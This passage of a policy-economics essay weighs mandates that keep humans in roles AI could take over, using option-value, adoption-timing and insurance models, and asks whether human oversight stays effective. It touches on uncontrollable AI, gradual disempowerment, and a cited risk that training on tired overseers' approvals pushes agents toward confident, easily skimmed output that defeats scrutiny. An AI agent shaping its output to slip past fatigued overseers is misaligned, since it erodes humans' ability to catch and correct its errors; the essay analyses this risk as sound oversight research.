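In the example, both values are 3.2 because delegating now and never delegating are worth the same. The two values would differ if the probability of the bad outcome were 5% instead of 20%.

| | 20% chance of harm | 5% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate now | 12 | 18 |
| Keep humans throughout | 12 | 12 |
| Wait without learning, then choose | 12 | 14 |
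| Wait, learn, then choose | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Quasi-option value | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Dixit and Pindyck's option value | 3.2 | 0 |

If the probability of harm is 5%, a society that waits still gains 1.8 from learning, but it would do better to delegate at once. Dixit and Pindyck's value is zero because the chance to wait is not worth using. With the other figures unchanged, waiting is better only if the probability of harm is above one in nine, or about 11%.

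Under Traeger's rule, acting now is best if and only if its benefit over never acting exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the value of being able to act later even without new information. In the 5% case, the benefit of delegating now rather than never is 18 − 12 = 6, and the sum is 1.8 + (14 − 12) = 3.8, so the society should delegate now. Showing that a mandate has a positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to show that it is worth having.

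### If a bad delegation can be undone

Return to the 20% chance of harm, and suppose that a society that has delegated has a 50% chance of restoring human control in time if the outcome is bad. It then gets 6 in the second period instead of −30. Delegating now is worth

10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−30)) = 15.6.

This is slightly more than the 15.2 from waiting. Because a mistake now does less harm, the break-even cost falls from 7.2 to 3.6, which is less than the mandate's cost of 4. The quasi-option value is still 3.2, because a society that waits learns as much as before.

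Waiting is better in this example if the chance of reversal is below four in nine, or about 44%. Anyone arguing for a mandate therefore has to estimate how likely people are to recover what they lose. That chance seems fairly good for many individual skills, but nobody has measured it for bargaining power.

The example also assumes that human control returns before the society suffers any of the loss of 30. The longer it takes to regain control, the less delegating now is worth.

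### Why adoption might be gradual

Societies can usually hand over some kinds of work to AI and wait with others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Their examples for AI include mass unemployment, cyberattacks, and disinformation that damages democracy. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. They suggest that secondary schools might be unable to switch back if language models turned out to harm learning.

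Nobody in the model knows in advance whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will. Suppose the probability starts at 20%, and a disaster that does happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

A planner who cares only about expected values should let a sector switch when

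αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the immediate gain, the difference between what the sector produces with the new technology (αQ_N) and with the old one (Q_O). The right side is the expected loss, which is the product of the probability of a disaster (μ), the rate at which it would arrive (λ), the probability that the sector could not switch back (η) and the loss to a sector that is stuck. That loss is the output the old technology would have produced from then on, plus the amount by which the new technology's damage (δQ_N) exceeds its output. The discount rate ρ and the growth rates of the two technologies, g_O and g_N, convert these yearly amounts into present values.

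Since μ falls over time and the new technology improves, every sector eventually switches if no disaster happens. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first. Adoption starts slowly and usually accelerates once people are fairly sure there will be no disaster. The planner is indifferent to risk, so, as in the wilderness case, caution comes entirely from irreversibility and learning.

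Adoption may need to be slower if the technology improves faster. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth in the technology also makes the damage grow faster. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth also places more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses a smaller share of the total.

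An earlier draft, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023), includes an example that assumes a 20% chance of a disaster, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance that a sector could not switch back. The last sectors should then adopt the technology after about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year, and after almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. But according to the draft's formula, the first sectors should switch earlier with faster growth, after about 9 years instead of about 18, because the technology becomes clearly better than the old one sooner.

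These numbers illustrate the model and are a poor guide to how long a mandate should last. The new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by waiting at first. This isn't true of tasks that AI already does better than people. The result about faster growth also depends on the damage exceeding the technology's benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman caution that their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

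Acemoglu and Lensman's model explains why firms might not wait long enough on their own. A firm that bears only part of the damage from a disaster will adopt the technology too early. The most harmful uses may even come first. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media company. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this, but a government would need to know a lot about each sector. A simpler policy is to prohibit the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster is unlikely enough. Acemoglu and Lensman do not discuss human-role mandates, but a mandate that covers a few high-risk fields and has an end date would be a policy of this kind.

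### Learning by using AI

Fisher and Hanemann assume that the government learns equally fast whether or not it develops the land, which they call "a very important assumption." This is reasonable for a wild plant, because people learn its value through research, not by clearing its habitat. Acemoglu and Lensman make the same assumption about AI, arguing that people can recognize many of its misuses before it is widely used.

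Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people may discover the harms of AI only by using it. In that case, waiting produces no information, and the need to learn about harms can be a reason to adopt AI faster. Gans compares "lab learning", which happens whether or not anyone adopts the technology, with learning by doing, in which wider use makes people more likely to discover a harm.

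Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, and that if it is harmful it also does damage of 3 in each. Without any learning, a government should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below one in three. Now suppose that full use in the first period would reveal whether AI is harmful, and that the government could then stop using it. At a 40% probability of harm, the government would expect to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.6 in the second, because there is a 60% chance that AI is harmless and use continues. The expected total is a gain of 0.4, so it should adopt AI. With these invented figures and no discounting, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 50%.

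If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing moves both optimists and pessimists toward partial adoption. With the same figures and a 30% probability of harm, a government that could learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere. One that learns by doing should start with about 58% of uses, so that it can hold back the rest if AI turns out to be harmful. At 35%, a government that could learn nothing would not adopt AI at all, but one that learns by doing should start with about 46% of uses. With lab learning, only the optimist would change its plan, by adopting less.

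The right assumption probably depends on the harm. Gans observes that testing before release works well for drugs and physical products, but is less reliable where the effects depend on how people respond. Laboratory tests can measure how often a model gets benefit claims wrong, but they cannot easily show what happens to students or public debate when everyone uses the model for years.

But using AI does not always produce the information either. The managers of the accounting firm in the previous section learned nothing about their staff's fading skills while the program was working. People have to do some of the work without AI to find out about this kind of harm.

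In a newspaper-style commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms while it is still possible to limit them, rather than letting AI spread as fast as possible. The two-period example shows how valuable such experiments can be. Suppose the society learns nothing by waiting but can find out the truth by delegating 5% of the work in the first period. If the outcome is bad, it is stuck with AI for that 5% and keeps humans for the rest. This policy is worth 15.04, compared with 12 for either delegating everything or keeping humans throughout. The policy is worth nearly as much as the 15.2 the society would get if it could learn the truth just by waiting.

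*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) arrives at a similar policy through a different argument. In its model, a regulator either approves an AI system at once or requires a trial with a limited number of users, and after a trial decides whether to allow a full release. The regulator needs this power because developers do not bear all the harm they cause and tend to be more optimistic about the risks. A tax would not solve the problem, because the regulator does not know what developers believe and so cannot tell how each would respond to the tax. The paper cites Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Claude Mythos model as an example of a developer limiting a release to learn.

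Trials work only if a small one is informative. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for the possibility that only a release to the whole population would reveal the truth for certain. Gradual disempowerment may be a harm of this kind. A trial in one benefits office can compare the error rates of officials and software, but it cannot show how a government would treat its citizens if it no longer needed any of them. This is a problem for defenders of mandates, because quasi-option value is largest when a loss is irreversible and people can learn about it in advance, and the loss most likely to be irreversible may also be the hardest to learn about. If nobody can learn about it in time, the quasi-option value is zero. A mandate would then have to be worth its cost on expected values alone, which lowers the break-even cost in the example from 7.2 to 4.

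Researchers may still be able to learn indirectly by following regions or ministries that delegate to AI earlier than others. They could see whether officials become less responsive to the public, whether strikes lose their effect, and whether governments spend less on education. This evidence would not settle what happens when human work is no longer needed at all, but it could shift the estimated probability enough to change a decision. The society would also have to act on it before delegation had gone too far.

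### Why more uncertainty is not enough

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) sets out a framework for deciding how to divide work between people and AI when today's division changes what both will be able to do later. It concludes that greater uncertainty alone does not make a human capability worth preserving, so knowing less about AI is not in itself a reason to keep humans in charge longer. A capability has option value if it would let people respond usefully to something that might happen. This condition is theoretical, not an experimental result, but it follows from the same logic as the wilderness case.

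The two-period example shows this. Suppose that delegation would yield either 8 or 20 in the second period. The outcome is very uncertain, but both possibilities are better than the 6 from human control, so the society would delegate whatever it learned. Or suppose that the probability of a loss of 30 rises from the original 20% to 50%. The outcome is now as uncertain as a coin toss, but the quasi-option value falls from 3.2 to 2. The society would already keep humans in charge if it learned nothing more, and learning is now less likely to change that decision. The case for a mandate is much stronger than before, but only because delegation now loses on average.

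According to Heydari, preserving a capability is worth more if it is expensive to reacquire, hard to replace, or especially useful in particular situations such as an AI failure. Rarely used skills can therefore be among the most valuable. One example is the ability to notice that a system is solving the wrong problem, because it affects which of the system's later actions people think to question. A defender of a mandate should be able to name the situation in which people would take over and explain what they could do then that the AI could not.

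Heydari also describes a benefit of human involvement that the two-period example leaves out. People who do a task and review an AI system's work on it may become better supervisors, give the system feedback that improves it, and discover which cases people and the AI each handle best. Keeping humans involved at first can make it possible to delegate more later, whereas a society that delegated everything from the start might never learn to delegate well. In the paper's simulation, human reviewers are scarce and the work passes through several specialized stages. Reassigning reviewers among the stages based on what people and AI had learned so far produced better results than the best schedule fixed in advance. A simple rule for choosing which stage to review next kept nearly all of this gain.

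For a benefits agency, this would mean assigning officials to the kinds of claims where the agency learns most from their work, and changing the assignments as results come in. A law requiring an official to decide every claim would give officials more practice, but the agency would have no way to compare them with software on real cases. The law's quasi-option value would then depend entirely on what other agencies were learning.

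## How large an insurance premium can the risk of AI failure justify?

Option value disappears if nobody will learn anything in time, but insurance can still be worth buying. A homeowner pays for fire insurance every year without expecting to find out in advance whether the house will burn. A society could pay to keep people in a role because AI might fail, even if it never learned how likely that was. An insurance premium, in this broad sense, is a cost accepted now to make a possible bad outcome less likely or less harmful.

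### Smaller losses and rarer losses

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished two ways to manage a risk besides buying insurance. Self-insurance, such as installing sprinklers, reduces the size of a loss, while self-protection, such as safe wiring, reduces its probability.

Human-role mandates can reduce either the size of a loss or its probability (self-protection), although this classification is a reconstruction. A task mandate reduces the size of the loss because it keeps people able to take the work back if the AI fails. A decision mandate reduces the probability of a loss if the person catches errors before they take effect. A stop button mostly limits the damage, because someone usually has to notice a failure before pressing it. Against gradual disempowerment, a task mandate would work as self-protection, because its purpose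 is to keep institutions dependent on people.

The distinction affects how much support a mandate gets from aversion to risk. The imaginary benefits agency expects to lose $20 million a year from a 1% annual chance of a $2 billion AI breakdown. A fallback team that halved the damage would save $10 million a year on average, and so would checks that halved the probability. But the worst outcome with the team is a $1 billion loss, while the worst outcome with the checks is still a $2 billion loss, plus the cost of the checks. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* finds, in line with earlier models, that more risk-averse people always choose more self-insurance but choose more self-protection only if the loss is unlikely enough. Many AI disasters may be unlikely enough, but a defender of a preventive mandate has to show this.

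Risk aversion adds little to the premium the agency can justify. A government of 300 million people can spread a $2 billion loss at less than $7 a head, so it can compare average costs with average savings. Keeping officials in charge of every claim forgoes $30 million a year, which is more than it would save even if it eliminated the risk of a breakdown. Keeping them in charge of a tenth of the claims would forgo about $3 million a year, and would pay for itself if it reduced the expected damage by 15%.

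No government can spread a loss that hits everyone at once. The arguments for very large premiums concern losses of that kind.

### What people would pay to avoid a 1% chance of death

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a "statistical life" when they write safety rules. This figure summarizes what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person's life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

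At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP, about $85,000. Jones calculates that if the danger lies within the next two decades, spending around 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much of the risk the money removed. This calculation includes only people alive now, so anyone who also cares about future generations should be willing to pay more.

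Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Jones cautions that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Covid also differs from an AI catastrophe in that people could see deaths reported every day and knew that staying at home would lower their own risk. The pandemic is decent evidence that people will accept large costs to avoid death, but it does not show how much a dollar spent on AI safety would reduce the risk.

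### How well the spending works

Jones's model addresses that second question with an assumption. People spend part of their income on reducing the risk for a number of years, after which the catastrophe either happens or does not. If they spend x, the risk that remains is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75%, as Jones notes in a set of slides.

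The table shows how the best level of spending changes when one assumption changes. The spending lasts for ten years.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
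| Statistical life worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a risk between 0% and 2% and a removable share between 0% and 100%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones saying "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

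These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose and are not probabilities. Nobody has measured how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove.

The baseline result is also hard to reconcile with its assumption that a life is worth $10 million. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch seems to come from the units in the March 2025 draft. To calculate how much risk the spending removes, Jones uses ten years of GDP as one unit of income but enters the value of a life as a multiple of one year's consumption. This makes the spending look about ten times cheaper than it is.

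If the calculation counts all ten years of cost and keeps the other baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Very large budgets are therefore defensible only with a higher estimate of the risk than Jones's baseline or more effective ways of reducing it. By the simpler calculation, a person who values their life at $10 million should still pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1% risk, if it can be removed.

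### Applying the sum to a mandate

Jones assumes that AI will be developed and leaves the question of how much risk to accept for faster growth to separate work. The policies Jones raises are slower development, a focus on narrow uses such as medical research, and a tax on AI chips to fund safety work. Jones does not discuss human-role mandates, so applying the argument to them goes beyond what Jones wrote.

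Suppose that all of a country's mandates together cut a 1% risk by a tenth, to 0.9%. That would be worth 0.1% of $10 million, or $10,000 per person. Spread over twenty years without discounting, it comes to $500 a year, or about 0.6% of GDP per person. This is the most that all the mandates combined could cost each person and still break even. Even that would be too much if safety research could remove the same risk for $50 a year.

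The weak point is the assumption that mandates remove a tenth of the risk. Jones considers two dangers: people who use AI to do something terrible, such as designing a lethal virus, and a superintelligent AI that humans cannot control. Requiring officials to decide benefit claims would not stop anyone from making a virus. Requiring a person to approve every order for dangerous genetic material might, and requiring that engineers be able to disconnect an AI system from the power grid might help with the second danger.

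Without a mechanism of this kind, the break-even test is too easy to pass. Over twenty years, the benefits agency's full mandate forgoes $600 million, the value of 60 statistical lives. In a country of 300 million people, the mandate would break even if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by one in five million. Nobody could detect such a small effect or rule it out. A defender of the mandate should therefore be able to say which route to catastrophe it blocks and roughly how often it would work.

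### Why influence needs a different price

Gradual disempowerment could leave everyone alive, in which case the $10 million figure does not apply. Economists derive that figure from choices people make about small risks of death, such as taking a dangerous job for higher pay. People rarely make comparable choices about small risks of losing their say in how society runs.

*The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) extends Ehrlich and Becker's theory to things that no market can replace, such as family snapshots, good health and freedom of speech. The value of such a thing depends on its owner's wealth and can be measured in two ways. The first is the most the owner would pay to avoid losing it, which cannot exceed what the owner has. The second is the payment that would fully make up for the loss, though for some losses no payment would. If people value the thing more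 as they get richer, the second measure is larger. Cook and Graham show that the right value for judging public protection lies between the two, assuming that people can freely insure their wealth. For a loss of political influence, the gap between the two measures could be enormous.

Their theory also suggests that cash is poor insurance here. Even at a fair price, a risk-averse person would usually not fully insure something irreplaceable, because the payout cannot bring it back. People promised compensation for lost influence would also have to rely on whoever had gained power over them to pay it.

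Unlike death, a loss of influence can also happen by degrees, and people's children may inherit it. Disempowerment might make extinction more likely, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, so adding a value for influence to a value for lives could count some of the same harm twice.

The calculation can still be useful in reverse. Suppose that mandates cost each person $500 a year for twenty years and lower the chance of permanent disempowerment by one percentage point. They are worth the cost if each person values keeping their influence at $1 million or more. This doesn't establish what influence is worth, but it shows how highly supporters of the mandates have to value it.

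### A worker as a fallback

Most AI failures will be much smaller, such as an outage, a case outside the system's competence, or a run of bad decisions. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm deciding how much to involve a worker in a task that AI usually does better. Involving the worker lowers output in the first of the model's two periods but leaves the firm with a more skilled person to fall back on in the second.

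Let α be the share of tasks that the AI completes correctly when it works, and s the share that the worker would complete alone. The firm chooses a level of engagement, h, between 0 and 1. When the AI works, output is

α − δh(α − s),

where δ measures how much the worker's involvement affects the result. When the AI fails, output is just s. If the AI gets 90% of tasks right, the worker gets 60% right and δ is 0.05, full engagement lowers output from 90% to 88.5% while the AI is working. Without engagement, though, the worker's skill declines.

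Suppose first that workers cannot leave. A firm that weighs these effects will engage a worker only if

βπ₂(φπ₁ + γ) > δ.

The left side is the benefit in the second period and the right side is the cost in the first. β is the weight the firm gives to the future, π₁ and π₂ are the chances that the AI fails in the first and second periods, and φ and γ are the speeds at which workers learn and forget. In the model, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because more skilled workers also earn higher wages.

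In one of the paper's illustrations, the AI fails 45% of the time in the first period and 35% in the second. The left side is then about 0.17, well above a δ of 0.05. If the AI failed only 1% of the time in both periods, the left side would fall to about 0.003, and the firm would not engage anyone. This kind of insurance is therefore often not worthwhile for ordinary work with reliable AI. It could be worthwhile if human work were much more valuable during a failure than at other times, as it would be in a hospital during an outage. If it were 20 times as valuable, the left side would rise to about 0.06, again above δ. Skills that lasted for more than one period would also be worth more.

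Singh and colleagues distinguish improvements in an AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from improvements in its reliability (how often it works). If workers cannot leave, a more capable AI in the second period does not change how much the firm engages them in the first, because their skill matters only when the AI is down. A more reliable AI reduces that engagement.

Greater reliability also makes skill harder to maintain, because workers in the model do the task unaided only when the AI breaks down. With the paper's illustrative learning rates, a worker needs an engagement level of 57% to stay at the same skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. A real firm can schedule unaided practice, and Singh and colleagues mention AI-free settings and a minimum number of unaided cases before staff get access to the system.

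The results change if workers can move to another employer and firms cannot compete on pay. Workers then prefer jobs that teach them something, so engagement also helps firms recruit. A more capable AI now increases engagement, because workers can learn more from it. A more reliable AI can increase or decrease engagement, which in one illustration peaks when the AI fails about half the time. A firm that only wants a fallback tends to engage its least skilled workers most, while one competing for staff tends to favor workers who are nearly as good as the AI, and these are not necessarily the people who most need the practice.

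### Why firms may buy too little cover

A firm is unlikely to bear the whole cost of an AI failure or to receive the whole benefit of its workers' skills. If it did both, it could choose its own premium, and there would be little reason for a mandate.

Workers take their skills with them when they change jobs, so one firm can benefit from training that another paid for. In one example by Singh and colleagues, two identical firms end up with opposite policies, one engaging its workers fully and the other not at all. The second earns more per worker, 7.73 against 7.47, because it later benefits from skills that the first firm paid for. Portability need not cause underinvestment if workers pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn, as Gary Becker argued in 1962 that they would. This requires flexible pay and beginners who can afford to earn less. Singh and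 colleagues find that if workers respond only weakly to what a job teaches them, competing firms invest no more in skill than a firm whose workers cannot leave, and typically less.

Firms that automate entry-level work may also cut off the supply of future experts, which Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the "Missing Junior Loop". Their model multiplies education by practice, so without any practice, no amount of schooling produces new experts. Simulated practice can replace real practice to the extent that it is realistic. Catalini, Hui and Wu cite research that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline fits their account, but it measures employment rather than expertise, and firms may have hired fewer young people for other reasons.

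Catalini and colleagues also argue that firms will knowingly use unchecked AI output, because checking is expensive and other people bear much of the risk. For example, if a private company with $100 million in assets ran the service with a 1% chance of a breakdown costing $2 billion, it could lose at most $100 million, so its expected loss would be $1 million a year instead of $20 million. It would refuse to pay $3 million for a fallback team that halved the damage, although the team would save society $10 million. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules that make firms bear such risks, and public support for verification and practice.

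Insurance can make the problem worse or better. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) show that insured people invest too little in preventing losses when their precautions also protect others. Deductibles, which make the insured bear part of each loss, reduce this underinvestment.

### Why insurers have to inspect the people

Customers would pay for staff who have kept their skills if they could recognize them, but a well-written audit or medical report no longer shows that the person who signed it could have caught a mistake in it. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) studies one solution, in which a firm promises to pay its client if its staff miss an AI error. The promise costs less for a firm with practiced staff because it pays out less often.

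In Bauer's illustrative scenario, the AI fails in 25% of jobs, and a client can prove an uncaught failure 60% of the time. Practiced staff catch about 84% of failures and unpracticed staff about 17%. If a firm promises to pay $100,000 for each proven failure, it can expect to pay about $2,400 per job with practiced staff and $12,400 with unpracticed staff. The $10,000 difference makes the promise informative about the firm's skills, because a firm without them would lose too much by copying it.

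Now suppose that an insurer agrees to cover 60% of any payment. The firm can promise $250,000 while risking only $100,000 of its own money. If the insurer charges every firm the same rate, the insured part costs skilled and unskilled firms the same, so the difference in their expected costs comes only from the uninsured $100,000 and remains $10,000. If the insurer inspects each firm's training and drills and sets a fair price based on what it finds, the difference rises to about $25,000.

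This is the intuition behind Bauer's main result, which is that more insurance capital does not make a guarantee better at distinguishing skilled firms from unskilled ones unless insurers examine how well each firm's people have kept in practice. Without inspection, extra capital can still move guarantees toward larger contracts. Cover also weakens a firm's incentive to preserve skills, because the insurer pays for part of each mistake, but inspection restores some of that incentive.

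In the model, an insurer acting alone does no inspection, because it bears the cost while clients and skilled firms get the benefit. Bauer therefore recommends rules that make AI failures easier to attribute, make claims cheaper to pursue, and require insurers to disclose their inspection standards so that firms can pay for stricter ones. Subsidizing insurance capital or raising liability caps would not help clients identify skilled firms if insurers do not inspect. Meanwhile, some insurers are withdrawing coverage, and exclusions for generative AI began appearing in general liability policies in January 2026.

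Bauer's numbers are not estimates, and no study has measured how the share of errors that people catch depends on how much they practice. The model allows only one standard guarantee, and it shows that skilled firms could use the guarantee to stand out, not that they would. As AI improves, even a well-designed guarantee stops working for small contracts, because once firms without practiced staff can deliver nearly the same quality, the difference in quality is worth less than it costs to certify.

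### Mandate, subsidy or liability

Liability is usually enough if someone can trace the harm to a firm, the firm can pay for it, and money can repair it, as with errors in a company's accounts. The firm can then decide how many people to keep in practice, or find a cheaper safeguard. Requiring insurance could extend this approach to firms with few assets, provided that the insurers inspect them.

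Subsidies make sense for skills that many employers need but none wants to pay for. The government could fund training posts, realistic simulations, or a few institutions that continue to do the work without AI, while everyone else could delegate it to AI. The Merchant Marine Academy unintentionally did something like this for the Navy when it kept teaching celestial navigation after the Navy stopped. This works only if the few people who keep the skills can take over or teach others quickly enough.

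The insurance argument supports a mandate most strongly when the possible loss is far more than any firm could pay, when nobody could prove who caused it, or when many organizations rely on the same model and could not borrow staff from one another if it failed for all of them at once. Power grids, payment systems and emergency medicine may meet these conditions. Liability is useless against extinction because nobody could bring a claim afterwards.

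Even in these fields, the law need not require a person to do every task. It could require firms to keep enough people to run an essential service without AI, give them a minimum amount of unaided practice, and hold regular drills with the system switched off. Regulators would have to test those people as carefully as an insurer should, since a firm could otherwise meet the requirement with staff who can no longer do the work.

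## Do human-role mandates preserve real control?

A law can keep a person in a role without keeping that person able to do the job. An official who approves whatever the software recommends may satisfy a law that requires a human decision, but would be little help if the software failed. Option value and insurance value both depend on people being able to take over when they need to, so a mandate that doesn't preserve this ability provides neither.

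### What taking over requires

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that a person overseeing an AI system can reduce its risks only if they can change what happens, know enough about the situation, are in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. A society that wants to take back a whole task from AI must meet a broader set of roughly five requirements.

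Someone has to notice the failure, which is easy when a system goes down but hard when it keeps producing plausible wrong answers. Sterz and colleagues mention overseers of self-driving fleets, whose work may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. People also need the competence to do the task unaided, enough time to do it before the harm is done, and the legal authority to act, ideally with the protection from dismissal that the EU's Platform Work Directive gives to overseers. Finally, they need a working alternative. Shutting down an automated benefits system only stops the payments unless the agency has the staff, records and equipment to decide claims another way.

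A takeover can fail because just one of these five is missing. If each had a 90% chance of being in place, independently of the others, all five would be in place only 59% of the time.

Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. Such choices may also affect how people see their job. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The result concerns feelings rather than performance, but people who feel this way probably have less reason to stay alert.

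The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the Act doesn't specify how these people are to stay competent while AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage without it.

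### What an uncertain takeover is worth

In the two-period example, keeping humans in control for one period was worth 15.2, compared with 12 for delegating at once. This assumed that the humans could certainly run the service if delegation turned out to be harmful. Suppose instead that they can take over in the bad case with probability q, and that the society otherwise suffers the loss of 30, perhaps because the officials had only been approving the AI's decisions. The mandate is then worth

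6 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × [6q − 30(1 − q)] = 8 + 7.2q.

The mandate beats immediate delegation only if q is above about 56%. If q is zero, the mandate is worth 8, since the society has given up 4 for it and still faces the same gamble. If each of the five requirements is in place 90% of the time, q is 59% and the mandate is worth about 12.3, barely more than delegating. If each is in place 85% of the time, q is 44% and the mandate is worth only 11.2.

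A society that delegates might also recover control. If it has a chance r of doing so in time, delegating at once is worth 12 + 7.2r, and the mandate is better only if q − r is above 0.56. The mandate's defenders therefore have to show that people would be much more likely to take over successfully with it than without it. Raising q by ten percentage points is worth 0.72, so the society should spend no more than that on training and drills that achieve such an increase.

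### How supervising AI may wear down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, give a reason to expect q to fall over time. They sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer." It concerns AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

An AI agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can follow them. It keeps sending approval requests, and because most are harmless, the person starts approving them without much thought. The person also weighs evidence and does the work less often, so their vigilance declines, and then their skill. This leaves them poorly prepared when a rare and difficult failure occurs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

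Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate their systems. If tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training could push agents to produce more of them, which would make real scrutiny even harder.

Some of their evidence comes from software development. Experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies they cite found that people accept wrong suggestions from automated systems, are more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they see it before forming their own, and mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy. They also cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity.

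This evidence is good on inattention and misplaced trust, but weaker on lasting loss of ability. Brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether someone could catch an agent's mistake a year later, and Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a risk, not as something they have observed. Two experiments cited by Singh and colleagues measure skill more directly. Programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided. High school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more problems while they had it, but after losing access they did worse than classmates who had never used it. Both groups were still learning, so the results are more relevant to training new experts than to whether existing experts lose their skills.

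Gan and Gan distinguish between overseers who have lost track of the current situation, those who defer to the software, and those whose competence has declined. A break or a better interface might help the first two fairly quickly, but the third group needs practice.

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for all three. Developers could have users record their own judgment before they see the agent's, and require explicit checks before consequential steps. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI, and drop productivity targets that reward quick approval. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output and send people who miss them for rest or retraining. Planted errors would be especially useful for judging a mandate, because the share people catch directly estimates one part of q. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge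 that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and people may dislike systems designed to make them think harder.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and asks the user to authorize them. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation, and only studies that follow overseers for years could show how much to expect.

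### A simulation of dependence on AI

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to put numbers on the loss of capability. This is a model, not an observation of what has happened to any group of workers. In it, people's capability, H, ranges from 0 to 1 and changes at the rate

α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

where D is the share of work they delegate and α and β are the speeds of learning and forgetting. People learn only from the work they still do, and learn very slowly if they have almost no skill to build on. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate. A second equation makes delegation grow when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and when other people are delegating too.

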